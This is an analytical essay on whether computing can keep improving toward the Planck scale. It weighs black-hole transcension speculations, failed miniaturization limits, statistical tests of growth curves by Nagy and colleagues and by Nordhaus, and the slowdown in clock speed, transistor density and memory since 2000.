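Black holes could supply energy. The physicist Roger Penrose described how a civilization could extract some of a rotating black hole's rotational energy by dropping matter into it, and gas spiralling into such a hole releases energy up to about 50 times more efficiently than fusion in a star. Others have suggested using black holes as waste dumps and starship engines. Scientists would want them because their interiors challenge quantum mechanics, general relativity and thermodynamics all at once. A black hole could also serve as a telescope. The Sun's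 gravity bends light to a focus that begins at 550 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and a denser, heavier object would make a more powerful lens. Vidal, following the physicist Seth Lloyd, suggests that a black hole may even be the ultimate computer.

The last argument is about survival. In about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant, and a civilization that wants to survive will have to re-engineer its star or leave. Eventually stars will stop forming throughout the universe. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested hibernating near a black hole, where time runs slowly, though Vidal notes that the original plan fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Others have suggested making new universes.

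A civilization may have all of these motives for wanting a black hole and still be unable to make or control one, just as people had good reasons to want to turn lead into gold but could not. Vidal says that readers who dislike speculation can skip the motives and assume that a civilization will develop to BΩ, but an extrapolation to the Planck scale has to establish that it can.

There is also a mismatch of scale. A black hole of three solar masses has a radius of about nine kilometres. Using it as a power source would be an enormous feat of large-scale engineering, but it would not require building anything 10⁻³⁵ metres long. Vidal suggests that some of the 18 systems then known in which a black hole draws gas from a companion star may belong to civilizations that are type II on Kardashev's scale and BΩ on Barrow's, though he concedes that all of them may be natural. He thinks a black hole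 lighter than three solar masses could be a sign of artificial origin, but this is a weak test because two merging neutron stars can leave one behind. Even a clear sign that a civilization controlled the gas would be evidence of its skill at handling stars, with little bearing on how small its computers were.

### Smart's transcension hypothesis

Vidal credits the futurist John Smart with the idea that technology does ever more with less. The summary of Smart's chapter in *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009) describes a universe in which complexity develops in ever smaller regions of space and time, on platforms that use matter and energy more efficiently and pack them more densely. Smart calls this STEM compression, after space, time, energy and matter. For computing, the claim is that each operation needs less of all four.

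Computing history supports part of this very well. At the rate Koomey and colleagues found, the energy needed for a computation halved about forty times between 1946 and 2009, a trillionfold reduction. Chips also became denser and faster.

In a 2021 essay, Smart builds on the trend to restate what he calls the transcension hypothesis, that advanced intelligence everywhere may be bound to move into "inner space", or ever smaller and denser domains, instead of spreading among the stars. At the physical limit, these domains resemble black holes, where civilizations might meet, pool what they have learned and perhaps start a new universe. The hypothesis would explain why astronomers see no aliens, since the advanced ones would have left the visible universe. It would also mean that planets with signs of life are rarer in the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where civilizations have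 had longer to disappear.

Smart uses an analogy with embryos to argue that every civilization should end up in the same place. Evolution is full of accidents, but an embryo develops predictably, and he thinks the universe has a predictable side of the same kind. An embryo, however, follows a programme that many generations of ancestors have shaped. To give the universe ancestors, Smart borrows the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that black holes give birth to new universes with slightly different physical constants. Universes that make many black holes would then have the most descendants. In the full chapter, published in NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, Smart adds intelligence to the cycle and describes black holes as an ideal attractor for it.

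If Smolin is wrong about black holes, the analogy loses the feature that makes development predictable. Smart describes his framework as speculative philosophy. He estimates that about 95 percent of what happens in complex systems is unpredictable evolution and only 5 percent is predictable development, but says he is unclear about the reasons for this split. If transistors stop shrinking, their whole history could turn out to belong to the unpredictable 95 percent. We could use the hypothesis to forecast computing only if we already knew that miniaturization belongs to the predictable 5 percent. In the 2021 essay, Smart still calls accelerating change obvious but admits that there is no science of it.

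The step from efficiency to moving inward is also doubtful. Total energy use can rise even as each computation uses less, because people may do far more computing, as they have. Vidal makes the same point in answering the objection to his proposal that efficient civilizations would use black holes too tiny to detect. He replies that humanity has always used more energy while becoming more efficient. If he is right, a civilization could shrink its computers while spreading across the galaxy.

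Computing at the Planck scale is, for now, a philosophical speculation by the definitions in Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013). Vidal calls a speculation scientific if there are strong reasons to expect future observations to support or refute it, and philosophical if it extends existing knowledge to answer some fundamental question. For example, Giordano Bruno's sixteenth-century belief that other stars have planets was philosophical at the time, became scientific when astronomers learned how to search for planets, and turned out to be true. Bruno also believed that a substance called aether fills the universe, an idea physicists have since abandoned. Vidal warns that extrapolations to extreme densities and energies are very uncertain, partly because there is no established theory of quantum gravity.

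### The limits that engineers passed

A more practical argument is that people have wrongly predicted the end of miniaturization before. In *Scaling down to Planck's length?*, a University of Toronto page he wrote in 2006 and updated in 2007, the electrical engineer Sorin Voinigescu recalls that most scientists and engineers in the early 1990s thought device physics would stop transistors from shrinking below 100 nanometres. By 2007, factories were making transistors with gates shorter than 32 nanometres. In 2004, TSMC researchers had already shown working transistors with 5-nanometre gates. These contained only several thousand silicon atoms, yet showed no obvious quantum effects at room temperature. They behaved much like the transistors that Andrew Grove, who later ran Intel, had studied in the early 1960s, which were 4,000 times longer.

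Voinigescu concludes that engineers can keep shrinking devices if they believe they can. A nanometre is 26 powers of ten longer than the Planck length, and he jokes that the industry's planning committee need only keep meeting every two years for the next 26 decades.

The story is good evidence against trusting a limit just because experts believe in it, but it only weakly supports extrapolating to the Planck length. The experts were wrong by a little over four halvings, from 100 nanometres to 5, while getting from 100 nanometres to the Planck length takes 92.

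The type of limit matters even more. The 100-nanometre barrier was a judgement about what engineers could do with the transistors they knew, and they got past it by changing the materials and the shape. But no redesign can make a silicon switch narrower than one silicon atom. Somebody might make a smaller switch out of something else, but the history of silicon transistors is no evidence that something suitable exists. Prohibitions that physicists have derived from well-tested laws have a much better record. Inventors have been trying to build perpetual motion machines for centuries, and all of them have failed. The 100-nanometre story also doesn't show that smaller parts will stay affordable. Voinigescu reports that most chip manufacturers were by then more worried about economics than about device physics.

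Stories of failed limits are also a biased sample, because limits that hold make less interesting stories. Moore predicted in 1975 that growth would slow down, and it did. Kurzweil overestimated progress when he expected features a few atoms wide by 2019. Intel's research transistor, made long after Voinigescu wrote, has a 6-nanometre gate, slightly longer than that of TSMC's 2004 transistor. Intel was aiming for good performance rather than the shortest gate, so this doesn't prove that gates can't be shorter than 5 nanometres, but it does suggest that halving their length is no longer easy.

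### Is a long trend evidence for unknown physics?

Someone who accepts all this might still feel that such a long trend must be some evidence that it will continue. Two people argued about this in the comments on *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a post from about 2011 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

The post describes minds that run on electronic hardware. A mind a million times faster than a human one would live through a subjective year in about thirty seconds, and light would seem to it to travel at 300 metres per second, about the speed of a jetliner. At a billion times human speed, light would cover 30 centimetres per subjective second. (The post mistakenly gives 300 centimetres, which understates the effect.) Such a mind would have to be very compact to think as a unit, and the stars would seem unbearably far away.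 The post concludes that complexity will expand "inwards, not outwards". Several commenters objected that a single dissenter willing to wait could still colonize space. One objected that there isn't much room to expand inwards, because a small volume can hold only so much data.

In the longer dispute, one participant saw no reason why acceleration should ever end. He argued that acceleration had been the overall pattern of history, so a future reversal would be an extra assumption, and simpler theories are better. He expected computers to become smaller and faster until they reached the Planck scale and resembled black holes, after which new universes might allow growth to continue.

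His opponent replied that the trend has a known cause, from which we can also predict when it will stop. If somebody fills a bucket at a steady rate, the water may rise in a straight line for nine minutes, but that is no evidence that it will go on rising above the rim. People who expect it to stop there and people who expect a miracle would both have predicted the same nine minutes. Similarly, past growth in computing fits equally well with growth that stops at the limits of known physics and with growth that unknown physics will rescue. If the second was improbable to start with, it stays improbable. This also answers the appeal to simplicity, because the limit follows from accepted laws and the extra assumption is the physics that would lift it.

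We can check the reply with Bayes' rule. The odds between two hypotheses after an observation are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each hypothesis. If the probability of rescue by unknown physics starts at 2 percent, the odds are 1 to 49. The past was equally probable under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the odds remain 1 to 49.

This version leaves something out, though. The long trend might have taught us that engineers are better at finding successors to old technologies than we had supposed. Kurzweil's five paradigms include four takeovers. Suppose there are three possibilities, with invented starting probabilities:

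- **Luck:** each takeover had an even chance of failing, so four in a row had a chance of 1 in 16.
- **Ingenuity:** engineers always find a successor as long as known physics permits one, and growth then stops.
- **New physics:** engineers always find a successor, and unknown physics later lifts the limits.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of four takeovers | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 68% | 1/16 | 11.7% |
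| Ingenuity | 30% | 1 | 82.8% |
| New physics | 2% | 1 | 5.5% |

The trend therefore raises the probability of new physics from 2 percent to 5.5 percent, so the reply on LessWrong was slightly too strong. But nearly all the probability that luck loses goes to ingenuity, which remains 15 times as likely as new physics. Even a hundred more takeovers could not raise the probability of new physics above 2/32, or 6.25 percent, because each takeover is equally likely under either explanation.

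The answer depends much more on the starting figure. The first participant was surely right to argue that physics is far from finished. But the undiscovered physics must also permit controllable structures at scales where none are known, and people must be able to compute with them. If the chance that physics permits such structures is 1 in 10, and the chance that people can then compute with them is 1 in 5, the result is the 2 percent used above. Doubling both guesses gives 8 percent.

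A defender of the long trend could point out that new physics has kept it going before. Census clerks were using tabulators in 1890, before anyone had discovered the electron, and the transistor depends on quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out in the 1920s. This is a fair reason not to set the starting figure too close to zero. However, quantum mechanics gave engineers a better switch without raising any known limit on computation. Physicists in 1890 had no accepted speed limit for signals and no Planck length. Discoveries since then have added limits as well as devices, so future ones may too.

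A machine that broke a limit set by known physics, for example by storing more information in a region than current theory allows, would be strong evidence for new physics. If such a machine were a hundred times as likely under new physics as under ingenuity alone, one confirmed case would turn odds of 15 to 1 against new physics into almost 7 to 1 in favour. Every computer from the census tabulators onward has worked well within those limits.

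## Does the historical record rule out a constant growth rate?

The most careful statistical test of a constant growth rate is the 2011 study by Nagy and colleagues. They rejected a constant rate in all six series they examined, and that result holds up well. It is much less clear that growth kept accelerating. A single jump in the growth rate around the Second World War, with a constant rate before and after, could explain most of what they found.

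### Six series of record holders

The data come from Koh and Magee's 2006 study, which measured information technology by what it does, regardless of how it works. This allows technologies as physically different as punch cards and optical disks to be compared on one scale. For each of three tasks, Koh and Magee measured performance and performance per dollar, in 2004 prices.

| Task | Performance | Performance per dollar | Technologies |
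|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Megabits per cubic centimetre | Megabits per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transport | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second per kilometre per dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | Millions of instructions per second (MIPS) | MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

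Both studies used only record holders, so a machine enters a series only if no earlier machine in the database beat it. Nobody has a complete list of the computers ever built, but with this rule the studies don't need one as long as the database includes the best machine of each period. Nagy and colleagues dropped one entry, a supercomputer from 2001, after Magee confirmed that its figures were wrong.

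The six rejections out of six are better counted as three somewhat independent tests, because the series come in pairs. A denser magnetic tape, for example, usually stores more per cubic centimetre and also more per dollar, so the two storage series largely reflect the same inventions.

### A formula that can bend either way

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series. This kind of fit rests on four assumptions: the trend is straight, the errors are independent of each other, they are equally large throughout, and they follow a normal distribution. When Nagy and colleagues examined how far the data points lay from the fitted lines, they found that the first two assumptions failed. They replaced the straight line with a more flexible formula:

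y(t) = (1 + L × (a + b × t))^(1/L)

This formula comes from a family of transformations that the statisticians George Box and David Cox introduced in 1964. The constants a and b set the level and the slope, while L sets the shape. If L is 1, growth is linear. As L approaches zero, the formula approaches the exponential e^(a + bt). If L is negative, the curve is a hyperbola, and the exponent k in the usual hyperbolic formula equals −1/L.

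The doubling time changes by 0.693 × L years every year. If it starts at two years, it stays at two years when L = 0, lengthens to three years over three decades when L = 0.05, and shrinks to less than one year over the same period when L = −0.05. In the last case, it reaches zero after 58 years, at the finite-time singularity. Testing for constant growth therefore means testing whether L is zero. In all six series, L was below zero by a statistically significant margin.

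Nagy and colleagues also dropped the assumption that errors are independent. If a good design puts the best computer of 1964 above the trend, the best computer of 1966 will probably be above it too, so the two points are not separate pieces of evidence. Their model lets the correlation between two errors fade as e^(−gap/ρ), where the gap is the number of years between them and ρ is a constant estimated from the data. If ρ were ten years, errors one year apart would have a correlation of 0.90 and errors thirty years apart a correlation of 0.05. Three other patterns of correlation fitted less well.

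Any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form. *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about growth in population and output, includes the remark that even the Manhattan skyline would then qualify as a model. Allowing correlated errors makes it somewhat easier for a curve to fit, because a long run of misses on one side can then count as one chance deviation instead of many. The constant exponential failed even with correlated errors, which makes its rejection more convincing. But allowing them also makes it harder to tell the remaining curves apart.

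A negative L also implies a date for the singularity, T = −(a + 1/L)/b, which is very sensitive to the estimate of L. If the doubling time is now 1.5 years, the singularity is 72 years away with L = −0.03, 43 years away with L = −0.05, and 31 years away with L = −0.07. Nagy and colleagues calculated a date for each series and concluded that the uncertainties were much too large for the dates to be meaningful.

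Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, give an example of how such a trend breaks down. In a 1960 paper, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to the growth of the human population. The curve matched the historical figures very well and became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, so the hyperbola started to fail about sixty years before its singularity.

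### Four curves compared

A negative L means that the record bends upward on a logarithmic scale, but many curves do that. Nagy and colleagues therefore tried two more: Kurzweil's double exponential, and a pair of exponentials that meet in a break year B:

log y = a + b × t, up to year B

log y = a + b × t + c × (t − B), after year B

This two-piece curve has a constant growth rate of b before the break and b + c after it. The investor Steve Jurvetson had warned the researchers that people can tell almost any story by choosing where to divide a series, so they let the fitting procedure choose the break point, B.

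To compare the curves, they used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of data points) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the fitted curve, and a lower BIC is better. A more flexible curve can always fit the data at least as well as a simpler one, so the first term penalizes extra parameters. An extra parameter improves the score only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than the square root of the number of data points. In a series of 25 points, it must make the data more than five times as probable.

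| Curve | Parameters, including two for the errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Fails in all six series |
| Double exponential | 5 | Scores worse than the hyperbola in four of six |
| Hyperbola | 5 | Scores worse than the two-piece exponential in five of six |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | Scores better than the hyperbola except for kilobits per second |

The two-piece exponential did best despite the heaviest penalty. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences far too small to rank the models, and said the double exponential might still give the best predictions. A second criterion with a smaller penalty gave similar results.

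They also tested the single exponential directly against the two-piece version and rejected it in all six series. The p-values from this test probably overstate the evidence somewhat, because trying every possible break year and keeping the best one gives many chances to find an accidental bend, and the standard test doesn't correct for this. The test of L does not have this problem, so the case against a constant rate doesn't depend on the break test.

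Nagy and colleagues distrusted the two-piece curve for a different reason. If the growth rate changed once without explanation, it could change again, so the curve gives little guidance about the future. This is a good objection to forecasting with the curve, but a weaker one to describing the past with it, because there may have been one large change that nobody could have predicted. They write that doubling times have been shrinking "as time progresses", but in a two-piece exponential they shrink only once.

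None of the four curves levels off, although *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, reports that S-curves are the most common shape in technology forecasting. A plain logistic curve would have fit the data poorly, but a curve that first accelerates and later levels off could fit them closely, and none of the tests rules it out.

### Where a hyperbola might come from

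In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues suggest why performance might follow the Box-Cox formula. They define c = 1/y as the cost of one unit of performance, such as the price of a megabit when performance is measured in megabits per dollar. They assume that this cost depends on time only through F(t), the probability that an innovation has arrived by time t.

They make three further assumptions about the cost. It falls as F rises, it is never negative, and the costs of independent technologies add up. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so the function that links cost to probability has to turn products into sums. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that only the logarithm does this, apart from a constant factor:

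c = −ln F(t)

If a technology has a 50 percent chance of having arrived, the negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69. Two independent technologies with that same chance have a 25 percent chance of both having arrived, and the negative logarithm of their joint probability is 1.39, the sum of the two individual values.

The next step concerns timing. Suppose an innovation has many separate requirements, such as a purer material, a better lens and a new manufacturing process. It arrives when the last of them is ready, so its date is the latest of many dates. Statisticians know what the distribution of such a maximum looks like. If the requirements are sufficiently independent and there are enough of them, then for most common distributions F approaches

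F(t) = exp(−(1 + L × (a + b × t))^(−1/L))

The cost is the negative logarithm of F, and performance is one divided by the cost. This gives exactly the formula that Nagy and colleagues fitted.

Once F is close to 1, −ln F is almost the same as 1 − F, so performance is roughly one divided by the probability that something is still missing. When the innovation is 99 percent certain to have arrived, performance is about 100, and at 99.9 percent it is about 1,000. Growth is exponential if the probability that something is missing halves at regular intervals. It is hyperbolic if every requirement is sure to be ready by some final date, because the probability that something is missing reaches zero on that date. If very long delays are common, L is positive and growth is slower than exponential.

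The derivation gives little reason to expect a hyperbola, because all three shapes follow from the same argument and the value of L has to come from the data. The hyperbolic case also assumes that every part of the work meets a deadline, which is an odd assumption about research, where some problems stay unsolved. It also isn't obvious why the price of a megabit should equal the logarithm of a probability, or why one distribution should apply to a century of inventions from punch cards to optical disks. Nagy and colleagues offer the derivation only as a possible explanation.

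### Two centuries of computing costs

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, studied the same history using data on 253 devices, not just the record holders. He rated the early machines by how long they took to add numbers, since they could do little else. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which combines word length, memory, calculation time and the time needed to read and write data. For later machines he used standard sets of test programs. He linked these measures into one index.

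Because the index changes its measure of performance several times, large errors might accumulate over a trillionfold increase. To check for this, a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer was timed performing 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. This direct comparison found the machine 470 billion times as powerful as a person, which agrees very well with the index's estimate of 410 billion.

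Nordhaus calculated the cost of computing by spreading the price of each machine over its working life and adding operating costs. He assumed a real interest rate of 10 percent, depreciation of 10 percent a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. Between 1850 and 2006, computing speed rose about 2 trillion-fold, and the computing power a dollar bought rose about 7 trillion-fold. Measured against wages, the gain was 73 trillion-fold.

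Little of this happened before the war. Nordhaus estimates that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. He also describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo between a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry and the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. The abacus user won four of the five rounds, averaging 75 seconds in the addition round to the operator's 120.

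Nordhaus then fitted a trend to the inflation-adjusted cost of computing and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. He reports logarithmic rates, so 69 percent a year means the cost halves annually. The last column gives the corresponding doubling time of price-performance.

| Period | Fall in cost, percent a year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 115 |
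| 1945–1955 | 45 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 43 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 1.1 |

The figure for the years before 1945 has a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, so it is compatible with no progress. Nordhaus estimated that the break most likely came in 1944, though the years on either side were almost as likely. By then engineers were replacing mechanical calculators with the first machines that resemble modern computers.

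After the war, the doubling time in the table lengthened for four decades, fell to less than a year, and then lengthened slightly. This looks like neither a hyperbola nor a constant rate. Only the speed-ups of 1945 and 1985 are large compared with their statistical errors. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown between them or date it precisely. When he compared the typical machine of each decade instead, the slowdown appeared in the 1960s and 1970s.

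Comparing typical machines also has problems. The median computer had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, presumably because small personal computers had entered the sample. Koh and Magee's record holders avoid this problem because a cheap machine with modest performance sets no record for speed or memory. Both methods still show much slower growth in the early decades than in the later ones.

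### Thin evidence before 1945

Nordhaus found performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. Could errors like these have created the break?

Errors in the data can't explain why the growth rate changed. Suppose the estimate for 1890 is three times too high and the one for 1940 three times too low, which is the worst combination. Progress over those fifty years would then have been nine times greater than it appears, adding 4.4 percentage points to the annual growth rate. Growth before the war would have been about 5 percent a year instead of 0.6, still far below the 45 percent a year of the following decade.

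They do make it very hard to know what happened within the early period. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that computation per dollar rose about tenfold every twenty years before the 1940s in the Koh and Magee data, as extended by Muehlhauser and Rieber. That is a doubling every six years, whereas Nordhaus found almost no trend. The two series therefore give different starting points for judging whether growth was already accelerating before 1940.

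The rule of keeping only record holders makes early errors worse. If a database overstates one machine's performance threefold, the rule excludes every genuine record until real progress catches up. At the post-war rate of 45 percent a year, this takes less than two and a half years. At 3 percent, roughly the rate at which Nordhaus found speed improving before the war, it takes 37 years. A single mistake in the 1890s could therefore flatten the curve for decades and make the later rise look more sudden.

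The two histories are also less independent than they seem. AI Impacts reports that Koh and Magee took much of their data on computation per dollar from Moravec, as Nordhaus did in a 2001 version of his study. For the 2007 version, Nordhaus used US Army manuals, Knight's work and a list of processors compiled by John McCallum. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also used McCallum's list when they estimated in 2008 that computation per dollar had risen tenfold every 5.6 years. They also found a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by faster growth. Their results agree with Nordhaus's for the post-war decades partly because both studies used McCallum's list.

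### One break or continuing acceleration?

Growth that is constant except for a single change in rate can easily be mistaken for continuing acceleration. For example, a hypothetical technology's performance might double every six years from 1890 to 1945 and every 18 months from 1945 to 2005. These are roughly the rates that AI Impacts reports for computation per dollar before and after the 1940s.

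An ordinary least squares fit of a hyperbola to the logarithms of eleven evenly spaced points from this imaginary history gives an L of about −0.045 and a singularity in the early 2030s. The fit implies that by 2005 the doubling time has fallen to ten months and is still shrinking, although it has actually been 18 months for sixty years. A negative L is therefore not evidence that growth was still accelerating at the end of the record.

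The hyperbola typically misses this history by a factor of four, and by a factor of about twelve just after the break. The two-piece curve would clearly fit better if the data were clean and plentiful, but its advantage would be smaller with sparse data and correlated errors. Nagy and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the two-piece curve slightly ahead in five of six series.

A more direct check is to examine only the years after 1945 in Nordhaus's table. A straight line fitted to his six post-war growth rates rises by 4.5 percentage points per decade, with a standard error of 4.4. The test is crude because it treats each decade as one equally reliable observation, but it shows that the evidence for steady post-war acceleration is weak. Including the pre-war rate makes the upward trend obvious, but nearly all of that trend comes from the single jump between the pre-war and post-war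 rates.

The choice of benchmark adds further uncertainty. Nordhaus compared two sets of test programs on the same 30 personal computers, sold within a year of each other. Performance per dollar improved by 38 percent a year on one set and 24 percent on the other. From 1992 to 2002, his own index rose by 62 percent a year and an alternative index by 52 percent. That ten-point gap is more than twice the supposed acceleration per decade.

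Nordhaus gives two reasons why computing may have improved faster than his index shows. Modern computers perform tasks that no earlier machine could do at any price, and the index doesn't account for this. Buyers also pay for much besides computation. In late 2005, the processor in one Dell computer cost $218, while the whole machine cost $809. He estimates that leaving out the other parts would raise the annual fall in price over forty years from 45 to 48 percent. A correction of three percentage points is too small to turn a constant post-war rate into a clearly accelerating one.

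The speed-up of 1985 is the best evidence against the one-break account. It is nearly as statistically significant as the wartime break, and growth also speeds up in 1985 in Gray's separate history. The cost of computation fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980, and by 64 percent a year after 1980. So a break before 1950 can't explain the whole pattern in Nordhaus's data. But the 1985 speed-up followed a slow decade, so part of it may have been a recovery. Two jumps with a slowdown between them could be the start of a longer series of accelerations, or irregular growth around a post-war average.

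The question is more open for storage and communication, since Nordhaus's break concerns calculation. There is no obvious reason why the capacity of a telegraph or telephone cable should have changed in the same year that electronic computers arrived. Both fields had their own technological changes, from punch cards to magnetic tape and from simple cables to optical fibre. Nagy and colleagues also rejected a constant rate for these fields, but they declined to interpret any of their fitted break years as a technological revolution.

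### How well do fitted curves predict?

Not everyone who studied these data saw acceleration. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, examined more than 40 cases, with annual growth rates from about 1 to 45 percent, and described long records of technical performance as "noisy" exponentials. He later helped Nagy and colleagues with the data in which they found acceleration. The findings differ partly because Magee had fitted constant rates without testing whether a changing rate would fit better.

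The idea of a constant growth rate remains popular. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) says a consistent body of evidence shows constant yearly rates of improvement over the long term, and cites Nordhaus's 2007 study as part of that evidence. The citation is odd, because that study's main findings include a major break in the trend. Still, a constant rate may be good enough for a single technology over a few decades.

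Magee also shows how a fitted curve can mislead. He fitted a logistic curve to the data Moore had in 1965 and got a ceiling of fewer than 10,000 components per chip. The curve matched the data well enough to give a definite limit, but by 2008 chips had about a billion components, at least 100,000 times that limit.

Nagy and colleagues acknowledge the same danger in their own work. They compared all four curves by fitting them to the same data, and they call such fits an unreliable guide to the future. A better test is to hide the later part of a series, fit each curve to the earlier part and see which one best predicts the hidden points. Nagy and three co-authors later studied how well different laws forecast the costs of 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2012). One was a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls at a constant rate over time.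 Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Both fitted past data equally well, which an outside engineer called surprising in MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*. But this comparison doesn't settle whether a hyperbola would forecast computing better than a two-piece exponential.

Later data can distinguish those two curves because their predictions diverge quickly. For the imaginary technology with one break in 1945, the fitted hyperbola predicts a doubling time of about three months by 2025, while the two-piece curve still predicts 18 months.

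## Has growth sped up or slowed since 2000?

Nagy and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to twentieth-century data and held none back to test them, so the years since 2000 can serve as that test. Over those years, doubling times have become longer on nearly every measure of hardware.

| Measure | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed of Intel's fastest processors | 2.7 years (1971–2004) | 28 years (2004–2024) |
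| Transistors per unit of chip area | 2 years | more than 3 years |
| Capacity of a DRAM chip | 1.5 to 3 years (before 2014) | more than 5 years (since 2014) |
| Computations per joule at full load | 1.6 years (until 2000) | about 2.6 years |
| Computations per dollar | about 1 year (1985–2006) | about 2.5 years (AI chips since the early 2010s) |

### Clock speed and Dennard scaling

Growth in clock speed has slowed more abruptly than growth in any other measure of computing. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

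Until then, engineers had raised clock speed by following a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974, now known as Dennard scaling. A circuit that switches f times a second uses power in proportion to C × V² × f, where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the circuit stores per volt. If engineers reduce every length and the voltage to 0.7 times their old values, the capacitance falls by the same factor and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the chip gets no hotter.

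| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Dennard scaling ended around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. Each reduction of 60 to 100 millivolts in the voltage at which it turns on makes the leak about ten times larger, and shrinking the transistor doesn't change this figure, which depends on temperature. With the voltage stuck near one volt, every new generation would have doubled the heat per unit of area. Holding the clock speed constant reduced the problem but didn't remove it, as the last column shows.

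Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, explains that before 2000 each new generation of processors had a clock about 40 percent faster and gained another 41 percent in performance from a more elaborate design with twice as many transistors. Together these gains doubled performance. Processors became about 1,000 times faster in the twenty years before 2005, doubling every two years, but have improved more slowly since.

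The switch to several slower cores per chip made up for only part of this, because many programs can't use them all. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, eight cores make it only 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned that even chips with many cores would reach a power limit within a few years, and suggested designing circuits for particular applications as a way to keep improving performance. Chips for artificial intelligence have since been designed this way.

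The semiconductor industry did not foresee the end of the clock-speed trend in its roadmaps. Muehlhauser and Rieber note in their 2014 survey that Kurzweil used the industry's 2002 roadmap to project clock speeds up to 2016, and that actual speeds fell far short. The companies that wrote the roadmap knew their own plans better than anyone, so their error is a good reason to treat a manufacturer's plan as a target and not as a measurement.

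### Transistors became denser, but not much cheaper

Transistors kept shrinking after clock speeds levelled off. Zhang estimates that their density takes more than three years to double, compared with Moore's two years. He prefers density to the number of transistors per chip because manufacturers now put several pieces of silicon, called dies, into one package and count them as one chip.

Between two chips from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, the number of transistors grew faster than their density. The P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors on a die of 610 square millimetres. The GB300 of 2025 has 208 billion on two dies of roughly 800 square millimetres each. The number of transistors doubled every 2.4 years, which is close to Moore's law. Density rose only about fivefold, doubling every three to four years, and the rest of the increase in transistors came from using more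 silicon.

Zhang proposes a formula for the slowdown in which the logarithm of density grows as x / ln x, where x is the number of years since 1943. Whatever constants are chosen, the doubling time lengthens by only 17 percent between 1975 and 2025, for example from 2 years to 2.3. That is too little to match a change from 2 years to more than 3, which requires a curve with a sharper bend or a break.

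Transistors per dollar have grown even more slowly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did, after inflation. It has 13.6 times as many transistors, so a dollar buys 2.5 times as many as it did nine years earlier, a doubling about every seven years. The price also covers memory and Nvidia's profit margin, so the cost of manufacturing a transistor may have fallen faster.

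Larger wafers also used to cut costs, since they let a factory process more chips at once. Muehlhauser and Rieber mention that Intel, TSMC and Samsung had all bet on 450-millimetre wafers, but production had halted by 2014.

### Memory and disks

The slowdown in DRAM that Muehlhauser and Rieber described in 2014 has since worsened. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that 8-gigabit chips appeared in 2014 and that quadrupling that capacity will take more than ten years. Earlier fourfold increases took three to six years.

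Manufacturers have partly made up for this by stacking dies. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of DRAM dies that sits beside an AI processor. The largest stack held 4 gibibytes in 2013 and holds 64 in the 2026 generation, a doubling every 3.25 years. Two of the four doublings came from raising the capacity of each die from 1 gibibyte to 4, and the other two came from stacking 16 dies instead of 4. Capacity per die therefore doubled only every 6.5 years.

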